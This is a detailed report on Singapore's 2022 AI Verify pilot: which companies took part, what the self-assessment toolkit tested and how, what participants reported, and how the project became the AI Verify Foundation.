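# Singapore's AI Verify pilot of 2022 and the companies that took part

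## Who took part in the pilot and what they agreed to

AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their own AI systems against governance principles such as fairness and transparency. Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, Josephine Teo, announced it on 25 May 2022 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos and invited organisations from around the world to join a voluntary pilot. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's media and technology regulator, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the privacy regulator, developed AI Verify. Singapore's data protection act of 2012 designates IMDA as the PDPC, according to a footnote in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020).

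### Voluntary guidance before AI Verify

That document, usually called the Model Framework, established Singapore's approach to AI in private companies. The first edition came out on 23 January 2019 and the second on 21 January 2020, both at Davos. It is advice for organisations that deploy AI at scale, and it is based on two principles. An organisation's AI-assisted decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and human well-being and safety should come first in the design and use of AI. It recommends practical measures in four areas: internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected. A lender, for example, would consider how likely and how severe a harmful decision might be before choosing how closely its staff should supervise the model.

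Following the Model Framework does not excuse a company from any existing law. It also does not open the company to routine inspection, because the second edition limits algorithm audits to cases where a regulator asks for one in a forensic investigation.

The second edition came with a companion checklist, the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations. IMDA and the World Economic Forum developed it together, according to IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation*. Organisations use it to compare their practices with the Model Framework and look for gaps. *AI Verify*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, gives two reasons for this light-touch approach. The government counts on AI for economic growth and does not want to stifle investment, and a country of Singapore's size expects to accept global rules largely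 as they are.

A private checklist gives customers and business partners little evidence. MDDI's *Annex B*, the background paper for the AI Verify launch, presents the tool as a response to companies' need for an objective and verifiable way to show that they were using AI responsibly (MDDI is the communications ministry's present name). Planning had begun well before the Davos launch. PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* outlined the tests on 14 July 2021 and gave two officials' email addresses for organisations that wanted to take part. According to a notice PDPC posted the same day, the regulators were already working with unnamed "like-minded partners".

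### Early testers and pilot participants

Teo launched AI Verify as a minimum viable product (MVP), a first version with just enough features for early users to try and comment on. Some organisations had tried it or commented on it before the launch, while others joined afterwards in response to the public invitation. The two groups are easy to confuse, but the difference matters when working out what a given company did.

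The organisations from before the launch appear in the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), the joint press release of the ministry, IMDA and PDPC. It has ten entries:

- Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Meta and Microsoft
- the banks DBS and Standard Chartered
- Singapore Airlines
- UCARE.AI, a health-care AI firm, and X0PA.AI, which makes recruitment software
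- NCS, an IT services company in the Singtel telecoms group, in a joint entry with the Land Transport Authority

The release calls them "10 companies", though the joint entry brings the total to eleven organisations, one of which, the Land Transport Authority, is a government agency. It says they had "already tested and/or provided feedback". An organisation could therefore be listed for running the software on a live model or for commenting on a draft, and the release does not specify which organisations did which. "Early testers and advisers" is about as precise a description as the release supports.

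Several of the companies already had ties to the regulators. Google had belonged to the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data since the council began, and IMDA and PDPC developed AI Verify under that council's guidance, so Google helped guide the project as well as contributing to the product. IMDA listed DBS and Facebook (now Meta) among the organisations featured in the 2020 guidance, DBS for its detection of money laundering. UCARE.AI had supplied a published use case in 2019. These firms seem to have been on good terms with IMDA already, and it would be a mistake to treat them as a cross-section of companies that use AI.

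IMDA's article for the OECD's AI policy site, *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, describes early-stage testing with a small group of industry partners, followed by an open invitation to the broader industry. The pilot participants proper joined at this second stage. Microsoft's June 2023 release, *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI*, names IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS among the companies whose interest the pilot had attracted, but a company can show interest without testing anything.

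IMDA and PDPC founded AI Verify, so "founding companies" would be a loose label for any of these organisations. The not-for-profit AI Verify Foundation, which took over development in June 2023, had seven "pioneering premier members": IMDA, Aicadium, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce. Of the six companies, only Microsoft and Google had been on the launch list. DBS, Meta and Singapore Airlines joined as general members, who had less say in the Foundation's direction.

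The launch list has also changed since 2022. One version of the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page lists the Land Transport Authority separately and adds Basis.AI, bringing the total to twelve, while another version keeps the original ten entries. Basis.AI was a Singapore software company that APAC CIOOutlook describes as a supplier to DBS and Singapore Airlines and a partner of AWS. Aicadium, the AI centre of the state investor Temasek, bought it on 31 August 2021, according to Mergr's *Aicadium Acquires BasisAI*. The Foundation doesn't explain the difference between the lists. One guess is that Basis.AI advised the regulators in 2021 and was left off the launch list because it had been sold by then. Both versions of the page say only that IMDA and PDPC developed AI Verify "in consultation with" the listed companies, which is vaguer than the 2022 wording.

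### What IMDA offered, and what it did not ask for

IMDA's OECD article sets out four things that an organisation would get from joining the pilot:

- early and full access to the framework and toolkit, for testing its own AI systems
- reports from the toolkit, with which it could show transparency and build trust with its stakeholders
- the chance to give IMDA feedback and so shape later versions
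- membership of an "AI testing community", in which companies would share experience, build industry benchmarks and contribute to international standards

The press release lists three of the offer's four points, leaving out the community. *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* (2022), a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners from the following month, lists all four.

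All of these are presented as benefits, even feedback, the one item that asks something of participants, which is listed as a "unique opportunity". Neither IMDA's article nor the press release mentions a duty to publish results. The toolkit produced reports for a company's developers, managers and business partners, and the company decided whether anyone else saw them. The pilot version set no thresholds for acceptable results, and businesses would "determine their own benchmarks".

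The pilot was designed to use self-assessment without outside audit, so the company that built or owned a system also tested it. The stated reason was that companies could then keep their data and models on their own premises. IMDA's article mentions independent testers and certification bodies only as parts of an ecosystem that Singapore would need later. Rahmat Lim & Partners report that IMDA meant to release an updated version "at the end of the pilot", but they give no date. In January 2023, *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI* (Yeong, Lee and Tan, 2023), written by PDPC and IMDA officials, again invited companies to join and described voluntary self-assessment as "a start".

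This account of the terms relies on the press release and IMDA's OECD article, and there may have been other terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that only organisations that had successfully registered for the MVP programme could get the toolkit. Registration may have carried conditions, such as confidentiality, that IMDA did not announce. IMDA also issued a twelve-page document at the time. *Singapore launches world’s first AI testing framework and toolkit*, a news article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, summarises the document's principles and testing methods and mentions no obligations on participants.

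There is a reasonable case for terms this light. In 2021 PDPC had observed that thresholds for AI systems often did not exist, whether from industry or from regulators, so any pass mark in 2022 would have been close to arbitrary. One purpose of the pilot was to gather the material from which such values might come. Rahmat Lim & Partners list five aims:

- to validate that the MVP works on a wider range of AI systems
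- to identify where testing tools need more research
- to begin collecting industry views on acceptable metrics and thresholds
- to begin collecting good practice
- to explore compatibility with other testing frameworks

All of these are about the tool or the state of the field. IMDA was using the pilot to test AI Verify at least as much as companies were using it to test their AI, and a regulator that wants candid comments on an unfinished product has good reason not to scare off the people who might give them.

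A participant that disliked its results could keep the report to itself, and outsiders would not know that it had run the test. Outsiders also could not assess the whole toolkit without joining the pilot, according to Sarah Cameron, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, though she added that some who had piloted it spoke well of it at a conference panel in Singapore. Readers can therefore infer little about a company's AI systems from its participation.

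### What the companies said at the launch

These terms applied to newcomers, and the press release gives none for the early testers and advisers. The closest thing to a public record of what they agreed to is IMDA's *Annex A*, which collects a statement from each of the eleven organisations.

| Organisation and speaker | What it says it did | What it says about its own future conduct |
|---|---|---|
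| NCS (Ng Kuo Pin, chief executive) | Tested the "alpha version" of the software in April 2022 on one transport project | Nothing |
| Land Transport Authority (Ng Lang, chief executive) | Its joint project with NCS "contributed to the early testing" | Nothing |
| X0PA.AI (Nina Alag Suri, founder and chief executive) | Worked on the testing toolkit with IMDA | Is now able to test the toolkit across its business and adopt "some best practices" |
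| DBS (Piyush Gupta, group chief executive) | Worked with IMDA on "developing and testing some of their approaches over the years" | Nothing |
| AWS (Eric Conrad, regional managing director, public sector) | "Contributed" to the framework and toolkit | Is "committed to developing fair and accurate" AI services and to giving customers tools and guidance |
| Google (Blaise Aguera y Arcas, vice-president, Google Research) | Contributed to the MVP and to the Advisory Council | Is committed to supporting awareness of, adoption of and access to AI |
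| Singapore Airlines (George Wang, senior vice-president, IT) | Brought its data science and AI expertise to the making of the MVP | "Will continue to support" Singapore's efforts towards trustworthy AI |
| Standard Chartered (Pier Luigi Culazzo, group chief data officer) | "Supported" the framework | Nothing |
| Meta (Erin Egan, chief privacy officer, public policy) | Names no contribution; calls the framework a "positive development" | Looks forward to further collaboration with IMDA |
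| Microsoft (Brad Smith, president) | Names no contribution; applauds the government's leadership | Says that "we must commit to responsible practices" |
| UCARE.AI (Neal Liu, founder and chief technology officer) | Mentions its 2019 use case and continuing collaboration; names no test of AI Verify | Nothing |

Only the first four rows include any mention of testing, and they vary in how useful they are as evidence. NCS gives a month, a software version and a sector, and its client, the Land Transport Authority, confirms the project. This is the best-supported claim in the annex, although neither organisation says what the AI system did or how it scored. DBS's wording is much looser, since "some of their approaches over the years" could refer to the 2020 guidance as easily as to AI Verify. X0PA.AI writes of testing the toolkit rather than testing an AI system with it, and describes wider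 use as something it can do, without saying how much it has done.

AWS, Google, Singapore Airlines and Standard Chartered say that they contributed or lent support, while Meta, Microsoft and UCARE.AI offer only praise. Any of the seven might have run the software, and the "and/or" in the press release fits every case. A short congratulatory quotation that does not mention testing is poor evidence that the company did none, but the annex does not show that Microsoft or Meta tested a system with AI Verify before the launch.

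Promises were even rarer. Only Singapore Airlines plainly said what it would do in future, and it promised general support for the government's initiatives. AWS came closest to a commitment about its own products, since someone could at least measure whether a product is "fair and accurate", but it named no product, measure or date and did not tie the commitment to AI Verify. Google's pledge was about spreading AI more widely, and Microsoft's "we" seems to mean the whole industry. No organisation promised to run AI Verify on another system, publish a report or change a product in response to a result.

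## How a company tested an AI system with the pilot toolkit

A company that ran AI Verify in 2022 tested its model on its own computers, with its own staff. IMDA gave the software only to registered participants, so much of the public detail about it comes from the open-source version released in June 2023. The basic procedure seems to have stayed the same, though individual checks and screens may well have changed.

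### Choosing a system and loading it

The pilot toolkit was unsuitable for many AI systems. The launch annex, MDDI's *Background on Singapore's AI Governance Work*, describes a toolkit for binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes such as "repay" and "default", and regression models, which predict a number such as a price. The model had to come from a common software library, such as scikit-learn, TensorFlow or XGBoost. Its data generally had to be in tables, because the toolkit had only limited support for images. The toolkit did not support unsupervised models, which look for patterns in unlabelled data. Users loaded the whole model through a web page, and anything much bigger than two gigabytes might fail to load.

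A bank's credit model would fit these limits easily, but Singapore Airlines found that a chatbot would not. Most of the large systems that Google and Meta run for the public probably would not fit either. The AI Verify Foundation later let users connect the toolkit to a model on their own server, so they did not have to upload the model.

Once it had a suitable model, the company downloaded the toolkit and installed it on its own machines. It then supplied the model file and a test dataset of cases with known outcomes, called the ground truth. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes the technical tests as black-box tests, meaning the software sends cases to the model and examines its answers but not its inner workings.

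The company also chose the sensitive attributes, such as gender or race, by which the test would group people for comparison. These early choices largely determine what a test can find. For example, a lender usually has repayment records only for people it lent to, so it can't use them to count how many declined applicants would have repaid. If the lender chooses gender but not race, the fairness test produces no result for race.

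### Eight principles, three of them with technical tests

IMDA and PDPC based AI Verify on eleven principles common to international frameworks, including those of the EU and the OECD, and included eight of them in the pilot. The table follows IMDA's summary in *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*.

| Principle | What the technical test measured | What documents the process checks looked for |
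|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No test | Information for the people affected about intended use, limitations and risks |
| Explainability | Which factors contribute to the model's output | Reasons for the choice of model |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | No test | Records of where the model and its data came from |
| Safety | No test | Risk assessments, and steps taken against known risks |
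| Robustness | Whether the model still performs as expected on unexpected input | A review of what could affect performance, including attacks |
| Fairness | Whether the sensitive attributes bias the model's output | A strategy for choosing fairness metrics, and a definition of the sensitive attributes |
| Accountability | No test | Clear internal responsibility for the system |
| Human agency and oversight | No test | A design that leaves people able to decide or take control |

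The pilot left out security, data governance, and "inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being". A company could therefore complete every part of AI Verify in 2022 without checking whether an outsider could break into its system. Yeong and colleagues explain that well-developed testing regimes already existed for security and data governance. IMDA gave no separate reason for omitting the third principle, but one of its criteria was the availability of open-source tools or established methods, and it is hard to think of a program that could measure whether a credit model is good for society. The Foundation later extended the framework to all eleven principles.

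The toolkit broke each principle down into things a company could measure or document. PDPC had set out this structure in 2021, with a definition, testable criteria, a testing process, metrics and, where they existed, thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum describes how the structure applies to explainability, the principle that people should be able to assess the factors behind a system's decisions. A developer can meet one criterion by running a method that identifies what drives the model's decisions, and another by showing a preference for models that are inherently easy to interpret.

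For the first criterion, the process is a technical test of how much each input contributes to the output, and the metric is the resulting set of contributing inputs. For the second, the company writes down its reasons for choosing the model, including risks and trade-offs, and the metric is the documented evidence that it did so. The next level should be a threshold, such as a minimum share of the model's behaviour that the explanation must account for, but the pilot version set no thresholds for explainability or anything else.

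### What the technical tests did

IMDA built the technical tests from existing open-source libraries. For explainability it used SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which is based on the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are its prediction. An input's share is the change in the prediction when that input joins those already included, averaged over every order in which the inputs could join. Software usually estimates this average because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

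An example of the output appears in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a sample report on a mock credit-risk model at a fictional company. The toolkit ranks the inputs by the average size of their contributions across all test cases. Of the eight inputs, loan amount ranks first, followed by income, age, gender and race. Because the chart uses absolute values, it shows that gender affected the predictions but not whether men or women benefited.

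To test robustness, IMDA used the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit, which alters the test data and compares the model's accuracy before and after. The sample report uses Boundary Attack, which adds enough noise to a case to make the model answer wrongly, then reduces the noise while keeping the answer wrong. Accuracy falls from 50% to 26%. The report's summary calls this a large drop and suggests ways to make the model more robust, but its technical annex calls the two results "the same".

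The bigger problem is that the altered data can be unrealistic. Researchers developed this method for images, and the sample includes a warning to be careful with results from tables. One of its altered loan applicants has an age of 0 and a gender code of about 233,600. No lender would receive such a record, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence of how the model would handle odd inputs in real use. In the 2022 version, the robustness test did not run on regression models.

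The fairness tests came from AIF360, a library that began at IBM, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. Both companies had an interest in AI Verify. The libraries calculate how often a model is right or wrong about different groups of people, and there are many ways to do that.

### A fairness test worked through

The following numbers are invented. A lender tests its model on 600 applicants, half from Group A and half from Group B, and knows which of them would repay a loan.

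| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 180 of 200 | 75 of 100 |
| Approved, among those who would default | 20 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overall approval rate | 67% | 38% |

The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the model approves, and it is 90% in Group A and 75% in Group B. The false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers whom the model approves, and it is 20% in both groups. The overall approval rate covers good and bad borrowers together, and it is much higher in Group A, which has 200 approvals to Group B's 115.

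Better predictions would remove only part of the difference. If the lender raised Group B's true positive rate to 0.90, it would approve 15 more good borrowers there, and both error rates would match across the groups. Group B's approval rate would still be only 43%, because fewer of its applicants would repay. To equalise approval rates as well, the lender would have to treat equally creditworthy people differently based on their group. People would disagree about whether that is fair, and software cannot resolve that disagreement.

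The pilot toolkit included a "guided fairness tree" to help the user choose a fairness metric. According to the AI Verify Foundation's guide to the later version, more than 20 such metrics exist and no model can satisfy them all. The user answers three questions: whether fairness is about equal representation, correct predictions or wrong predictions; whose treatment matters most; and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. In the guide's example, an employer cares most that qualified candidates get the job, and a person makes the final decision, so the tree leads to the true positive rate.

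A lender with the same priorities would find a gap of 0.15. A lender more worried about giving loans to people who will default should end up with the false positive rate and find no gap at all. Both could have answered the questions honestly. (The names need care too. The guide and the sample report both swap the usual definitions of the false positive rate and the false negative rate.)

The lender that found the gap of 0.15 would have to decide whether it was too large, since IMDA had set no threshold. The 2023 sample also leaves this decision to the company, which receives no recommendation for further action if it considers a gap negligible and acceptable. The sample has a useful safeguard in its annex, which gives results for metrics the company did not select. A customer who received the full document could find an awkward gap there. But the annex covers only gender, the one attribute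 the fictional company chose, even though its model also uses race and age as inputs.

### Process checks and the finished report

For each process check, staff recorded whether the company had documentary evidence of a particular step, such as telling customers that a product uses AI or defining the role of the people who oversee it. The 2023 sample has 85 checks, of which 66 fall under the eight principles from the pilot. The fictional company answers "Yes" to 32 of the 85, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24.

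A company can answer "No" without its system failing. The standard advice in the sample is then to consider whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Under explainability, the fictional company has no record of why it chose its model and gives no reason for the omission, but the toolkit still produces a complete report. This makes sense for an internal review, where an honest "No" is more useful than a hurried document. However, customers learn very little from the fact that a company has an AI Verify report until they read the answers.

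At the end, the toolkit combined the test results and the checklist into a report, and the company decided who would see it. The sample also allows the company to group influential inputs into broader categories before sharing them if the list would reveal confidential information. A customer who read that "personal characteristics" affected the model would not learn that these included gender and race.

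### Whether the tests were "objective and verifiable"

The Ministry of Communications and Information introduced AI Verify as a way to demonstrate responsible AI in an "objective and verifiable manner". "Objective" is a fair description of part of the process. Once a company has chosen the model, the data, the attributes and the metric, the software calculates the results, and two people who run the same test should get much the same numbers. That is an improvement on a company announcing that its model is fair. But the company makes all the choices that come before the calculation, and in the lending example one of those choices reduces the gap from 0.15 to zero.

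The process checks are less objective than the technical tests, since someone has to judge whether a document is good enough to count as evidence. The results are also hard to describe as verifiable by anyone outside the company. Repeating the tests and reading the evidence would require the model, the data and the documents, which stayed with the company under the pilot's terms.

IMDA had sensible reasons for this design, though they justify the design better than they justify the word "verifiable". Few banks would probably send customer records elsewhere to try out unfinished software. An ethical standard would have needed mature tests and accepted thresholds, which hardly existed, and Yeong and colleagues add that culture and geography affect how people interpret the same principles. IMDA also acknowledged in the launch documents that AI Verify does not guarantee that a system is safe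 or free from bias.

In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, Kaye and Dixon (2023) surveyed AI governance tools around the world, including IMDA's software. They warn that such tools can create a false sense of confidence unless someone evaluates them too. They found "faulty fixes" in 38% of the 18 tools they reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, but that figure alone doesn't show whether AI Verify was one of the faulty tools. Their concerns do extend to SHAP. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, agrees with the concerns in their report, according to IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*.

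In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore. Kaye concluded that developers should assess such tools before release, but that some shortcomings may appear only in use, which is partly an argument for running a pilot.

The sample report gives the gap between men and women in the share of positive predictions that are wrong and in the share that are right. Those shares add up to 100% for each group, so the two gaps should be the same size, but for one class the report gives 0.04 and 0.026. The model is a mock one, so no real loans were affected, but a customer could spot a similar error in a real report without access to the model.

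Most of what a customer would want to know is harder to check. The report names the model file, but the customer can't tell whether the company still uses that model or has since retrained it. The test data may not represent the people the system affects. The company could have tried several datasets and reported the one that gave the best results, and a "Yes" in the checklist could refer to a thorough risk assessment or to a one-page memo. An independent tester with access to the company's systems and records could answer many of these questions, but in 2022 the tester would have had no agreed basis for deciding whether a gap of 0.15 was acceptable.

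## What the companies reported

Most of the public evidence about individual tests comes from the AI Verify Foundation's web page *AI Verify users*, which has accounts from Singapore Airlines, X0PA.AI, IBM, STRIDES Digital and Dell. The page has no entry for NCS or the Land Transport Authority, so their launch statements are the main record of their test.

The AI Verify Foundation collects these accounts to show how companies "have benefitted" from AI Verify, and it invites others to contribute by answering six questions. It asks which model a company tested, which version of AI Verify it used, how the testing went, what it learned and whether it would recommend AI Verify, but it doesn't ask for test results. Singapore Airlines and X0PA describe their experience in some detail, but neither gives a fairness gap, an accuracy figure or any other metric value. The Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit*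 page offers a dummy test report for download.

| Company | AI system | Version of AI Verify | What the company says it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Airlines | Joey, a chatbot for staff questions about HR | Beta, before the May 2022 launch | Changed its AI development process and its model card |
| X0PA | A model that predicts which job candidates will make the shortlist | Alpha, 2022 | Kept using the fairness checks |
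| NCS, with the Land Transport Authority | An unnamed transport project | Alpha, April 2022 | Nothing, in the launch statements |
| IBM | A credit-risk use case | MVP, in the international pilot | Planned to support the framework in its own governance software |
| STRIDES Digital | A model that predicts how busy electric-vehicle chargers are | MVP, June 2023 | Built the framework into its AI development |

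### Singapore Airlines

Singapore Airlines developed its chatbot Joey in-house and launched it in April 2021. Joey uses a language model to find and rank HR documents and frequently asked questions that match an employee's query. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*, the beta version of AI Verify did not support that kind of model. The airline instead used the testing framework and the process checks "where possible".

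The toolkit's fairness tests did not fit Joey because Joey ranks documents. The toolkit had no test, for example, for whether Joey serves staff who write hesitant English as well as it serves everyone else. It probably still would not have supported Joey a year after the launch, when the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) listed classification and regression as the supported model types. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* mentions only tables and images as data.

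The airline says the work took "a substantial amount of time" but gives no figure. Its staff had to learn how AI Verify organised its principles and criteria, work out how these applied to the tests and checks, set up a suitable computing environment and document what they found.

Afterwards, the airline added tests of the relevant principles at different stages of its AI development process. It improved its model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose and limits, and introduced a visual aid to quantify how explainable a model is. It also continued to teach staff about responsible AI. These changes concern how the airline develops AI in general, and it reports no change to Joey. It doesn't say which process checks it could not satisfy or how the visual aid measures explainability.

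Even so, this account is probably the most useful, because the airline admits that the measuring part of the software did not work for its system. This also helps readers interpret the airline's testimonial on the Foundation's toolkit page. The testimonial calls the toolkit "a great starting point" and praises the self-assessment checklist, which is the part the airline was able to use.

### X0PA

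X0PA had an easier time, largely because IMDA built the toolkit for the kind of model it used. Its software manages job applications for employers and uses gradient boosting to predict which candidates will make the shortlist. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It works well on data in tables, and the pilot toolkit supported XGBoost, a popular library for it.

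X0PA says in the AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring* that it first spent about two weeks learning what AI Verify offered, what input it required and what its output meant. It then set up a data pipeline to produce input in AI Verify's standard format, so that its staff could check for bias at any time. The two weeks seem to cover only the learning, and X0PA does not say how long the pipeline or the tests took. It reports no major difficulties.

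The pipeline is the best sign that X0PA's testing continued after the pilot, since a company would hardly need one for a single test. X0PA also says that it still uses AI Verify, especially for fairness checks. It says the fairness metrics helped it identify where bias might occur and choose input features when training the model. It doesn't say whether it found bias or removed a feature, which groups it compared, which metrics it chose or how large any gap was.

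The most important missing detail may be the ground truth, the known outcomes in the test data. X0PA's model predicts shortlisting, so the obvious test data would be employers' past shortlists. If those shortlists favoured men over equally qualified women, a model that reproduced them perfectly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes. A fairness test based on either rate would find no gap, even though the model would repeat the bias against women. Comparing the percentage of men shortlisted with the percentage of women would reveal a difference, but not whether bias or qualifications explained it. X0PA may have dealt with this, for instance by using later job performance as the outcome, but it does not describe its test data.

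### NCS and the Land Transport Authority

NCS ran its test less than two months before the launch, so its comments probably had a limited effect on the version Teo announced in Davos. In the launch statements IMDA collected, the Land Transport Authority said it was at a "nascent stage" of exploring AI for its work processes. That suggests an early project, perhaps one that no traveller yet depended on.

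NCS was working for a client, the kind of outsider that AI Verify reports were meant to reassure. NCS said the framework would help build trust among its clients. Neither organisation says whether the Authority saw a report, how long the test took or whether NCS changed anything as a result.

### IBM, STRIDES Digital and Dell

IBM joined the international pilot and tried AI Verify on a credit risk model. The AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* introduces the pilot by describing IBM's Industry Accelerators, which are ready-made tools for common business problems. The model may therefore have been a demonstration product rather than one a bank was using to make loans.

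IBM was positive about the testing process but said parts of the MVP "could benefit from crowd-sourcing international efforts", because the science behind such tests was young. It singled out the technical tests of robustness, explainability and fairness, the only properties the toolkit could measure. IBM was well placed to judge, since the fairness tests relied partly on its own AIF360 library.

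The IBM account also shows three kinds of chart from the MVP. A bar plot ranks inputs by influence, as in the 2023 sample report. A dot plot also shows whether an input raised or lowered the prediction, with a dot for each case. A force plot does this for one case at a time, so it is the most useful of the three to a rejected borrower who wants to know what counted against them.

IBM said it would support the framework in its AI governance platform and its continuous monitoring. IBM had a commercial interest in making this product promise. The promise is easier to check than most of the companies' statements, because a customer can look for the feature.

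STRIDES Digital is the business arm of SMRT, a Singapore transport company. Its model uses location and time to estimate the probability that a charging point is occupied, and the company converts the estimates into crowd levels for drivers, charge-point operators and vehicle fleets. In its account for the AI Verify Foundation, STRIDES says it piloted the MVP with a business partner in June 2023. IMDA released the software as open source that same month, and the Foundation still called it an MVP in its primer, so "MVP" here could mean either the restricted version or the public one.

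STRIDES reports, as one benefit, that building the framework into its development work helps it ensure that data is handled responsibly. The version matters here because the 2022 version left out data governance, though it did call for records of where a model's data came from.

The stakes were also lower than in lending or hiring. A bad prediction might send a driver to a full charging station, but the model isn't used to make decisions about people. STRIDES would have needed groups to compare, perhaps neighbourhoods, to run a fairness test. Robustness seems more relevant, because a public holiday or a broken charger could easily disrupt the usual pattern.

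Dell's role is less clear. Its account appears on the Foundation's list as *Building Fairer and More Explainable Solutions with AI Verify*, which suggests that Dell was interested in the fairness and explainability tests. In its testimonial on the toolkit page, Dell praises AI Verify as a framework for "honest, fair and equitable systems" but names no system or result. Dell also described itself in 2025 as a founding member of the Foundation, but membership did not require testing anything in the pilot.

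According to IMDA, the pilot interested more than 50 companies. Very few have published anything about a test, and those that have were presumably among the more satisfied.

### Companies without a public account

The Foundation's list has no account from seven of the eleven organisations on the launch list: AWS, DBS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Standard Chartered and UCARE.AI. DBS and Standard Chartered do not seem to have published one elsewhere either. When the Foundation launched in 2023, Google told IMDA that it was "proud to support the Foundation in its mission", a statement about the Foundation rather than a test.

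The sparse public record does not show that these companies tested nothing, because even the better-documented cases have gaps. At the launch, Singapore Airlines said only that it had contributed its expertise, and the public learned about Joey later. NCS is missing from the Foundation's list even though it gave the month of its test. The pilot's announced terms did not require anyone to publish, and a bank would have good reasons not to. Details of a fraud model could help people evade it, and a published fairness gap could bring complaints or a lawsuit.

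IMDA has since made a stronger claim about some of these companies. Its *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) says that AWS, DBS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, the Land Transport Authority and Standard Chartered "have tested AI Verify" and given feedback, whereas the launch release said "and/or". The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* says only that the launch companies were consulted.

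IMDA is in a position to know, so its 2024 statement is some, but not strong, evidence that all eight organisations tried the software. The statement appears in a promotional article that gives no dates and names no systems, and it could be a careless shortening of the launch wording. Even if it is accurate, an engineer can test AI Verify by running it on sample data, which would reveal nothing about the products that Google or Meta offer to the public. UCARE.AI is not among the companies that IMDA named.

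### X0PA's "AI VERIFY certification"

X0PA makes much bigger claims in its marketing than in its account for the Foundation. It describes itself on its website as "AI VERIFY certified" and as the only HR technology platform with this certification. Alvinology's *X0PA AI Launches Revolutionary Agentic AI Suite for Talent Acquisition* (2025) repeats the term, while Zawya's *X0PA AI establishes Dubai regional headquarters* uses the phrase "AI Verify endorsement". X0PA says more cautiously on its home page that it has "successfully implemented the AI Verify framework", but adds that the framework "validates" that its systems meet rigorous standards.

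The 2022 pilot relied on self-assessment without thresholds and offered no certification. The Foundation says in its 2023 primer that there is "no pass or fail".

The current framework does not certify AI systems either, although outside auditors can now use it. The closest thing to an official seal is the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a scheme to accredit firms that test generative AI applications for other companies. It was planned to open in the third quarter of 2026, well after X0PA began to use the word "certification". The Foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee or certify that an AI system is completely safe.

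X0PA gives its fullest explanation in a blog post, which calls AI Verify a "seal of approval" and says that systems confirm their ethical soundness by "passing these tests". The post names no certifying body and cites as evidence the Foundation's account, which describes X0PA's own testing. It also mentions X0PA's "AI Verify registration". The claim may have begun with that registration, since companies had to register to get the pilot software.

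According to the same post, the World Economic Forum has endorsed AI Verify. The post cites a January 2023 article on the Forum's website, apparently the one that PDPC and IMDA officials wrote. If so, the claimed endorsement is the developers' description of their own product.

X0PA tested a shortlisting model in 2022, but Alvinology's February 2025 post cites the certification in support of a new suite of AI agents, which the original test cannot have covered. X0PA says that its agents communicate with candidates and record interviews. They probably use generative AI, which the toolkit's technical tests could not handle. The AI Verify Foundation did not update the framework to cover generative AI until 29 May 2025.

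X0PA could fairly say that it helped test AI Verify and that it uses the software to check its shortlisting model for bias. An employer choosing recruitment software might well value that, and could ask for X0PA's latest report to see which groups the company compared and what data it used.

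## How the pilot led to the AI Verify Foundation

On 7 June 2023, a little over a year after the pilot opened, IMDA released the AI Verify code to the public and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit company, to develop it. Josephine Teo announced both at an AI conference in Singapore. Companies no longer had to register for a pilot to get the software, and anyone could change it or build it into a product.

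### Why IMDA opened the project

IMDA explained that one agency could not develop AI testing by itself. In the launch release, reproduced in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, IMDA called testing technologies "still nascent" and said it wanted to "crowd in the best expertise" from industry and research.

IBM had made a similar point after trying the pilot version, so the pilot may have strengthened the case. But IMDA had held this view from the beginning. Its 2022 article for the OECD, *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, already described plans for a testing community that would "crowd-source and co-develop benchmarks". The Foundation looks more like a formal version of that plan than an idea that came out of the pilot.

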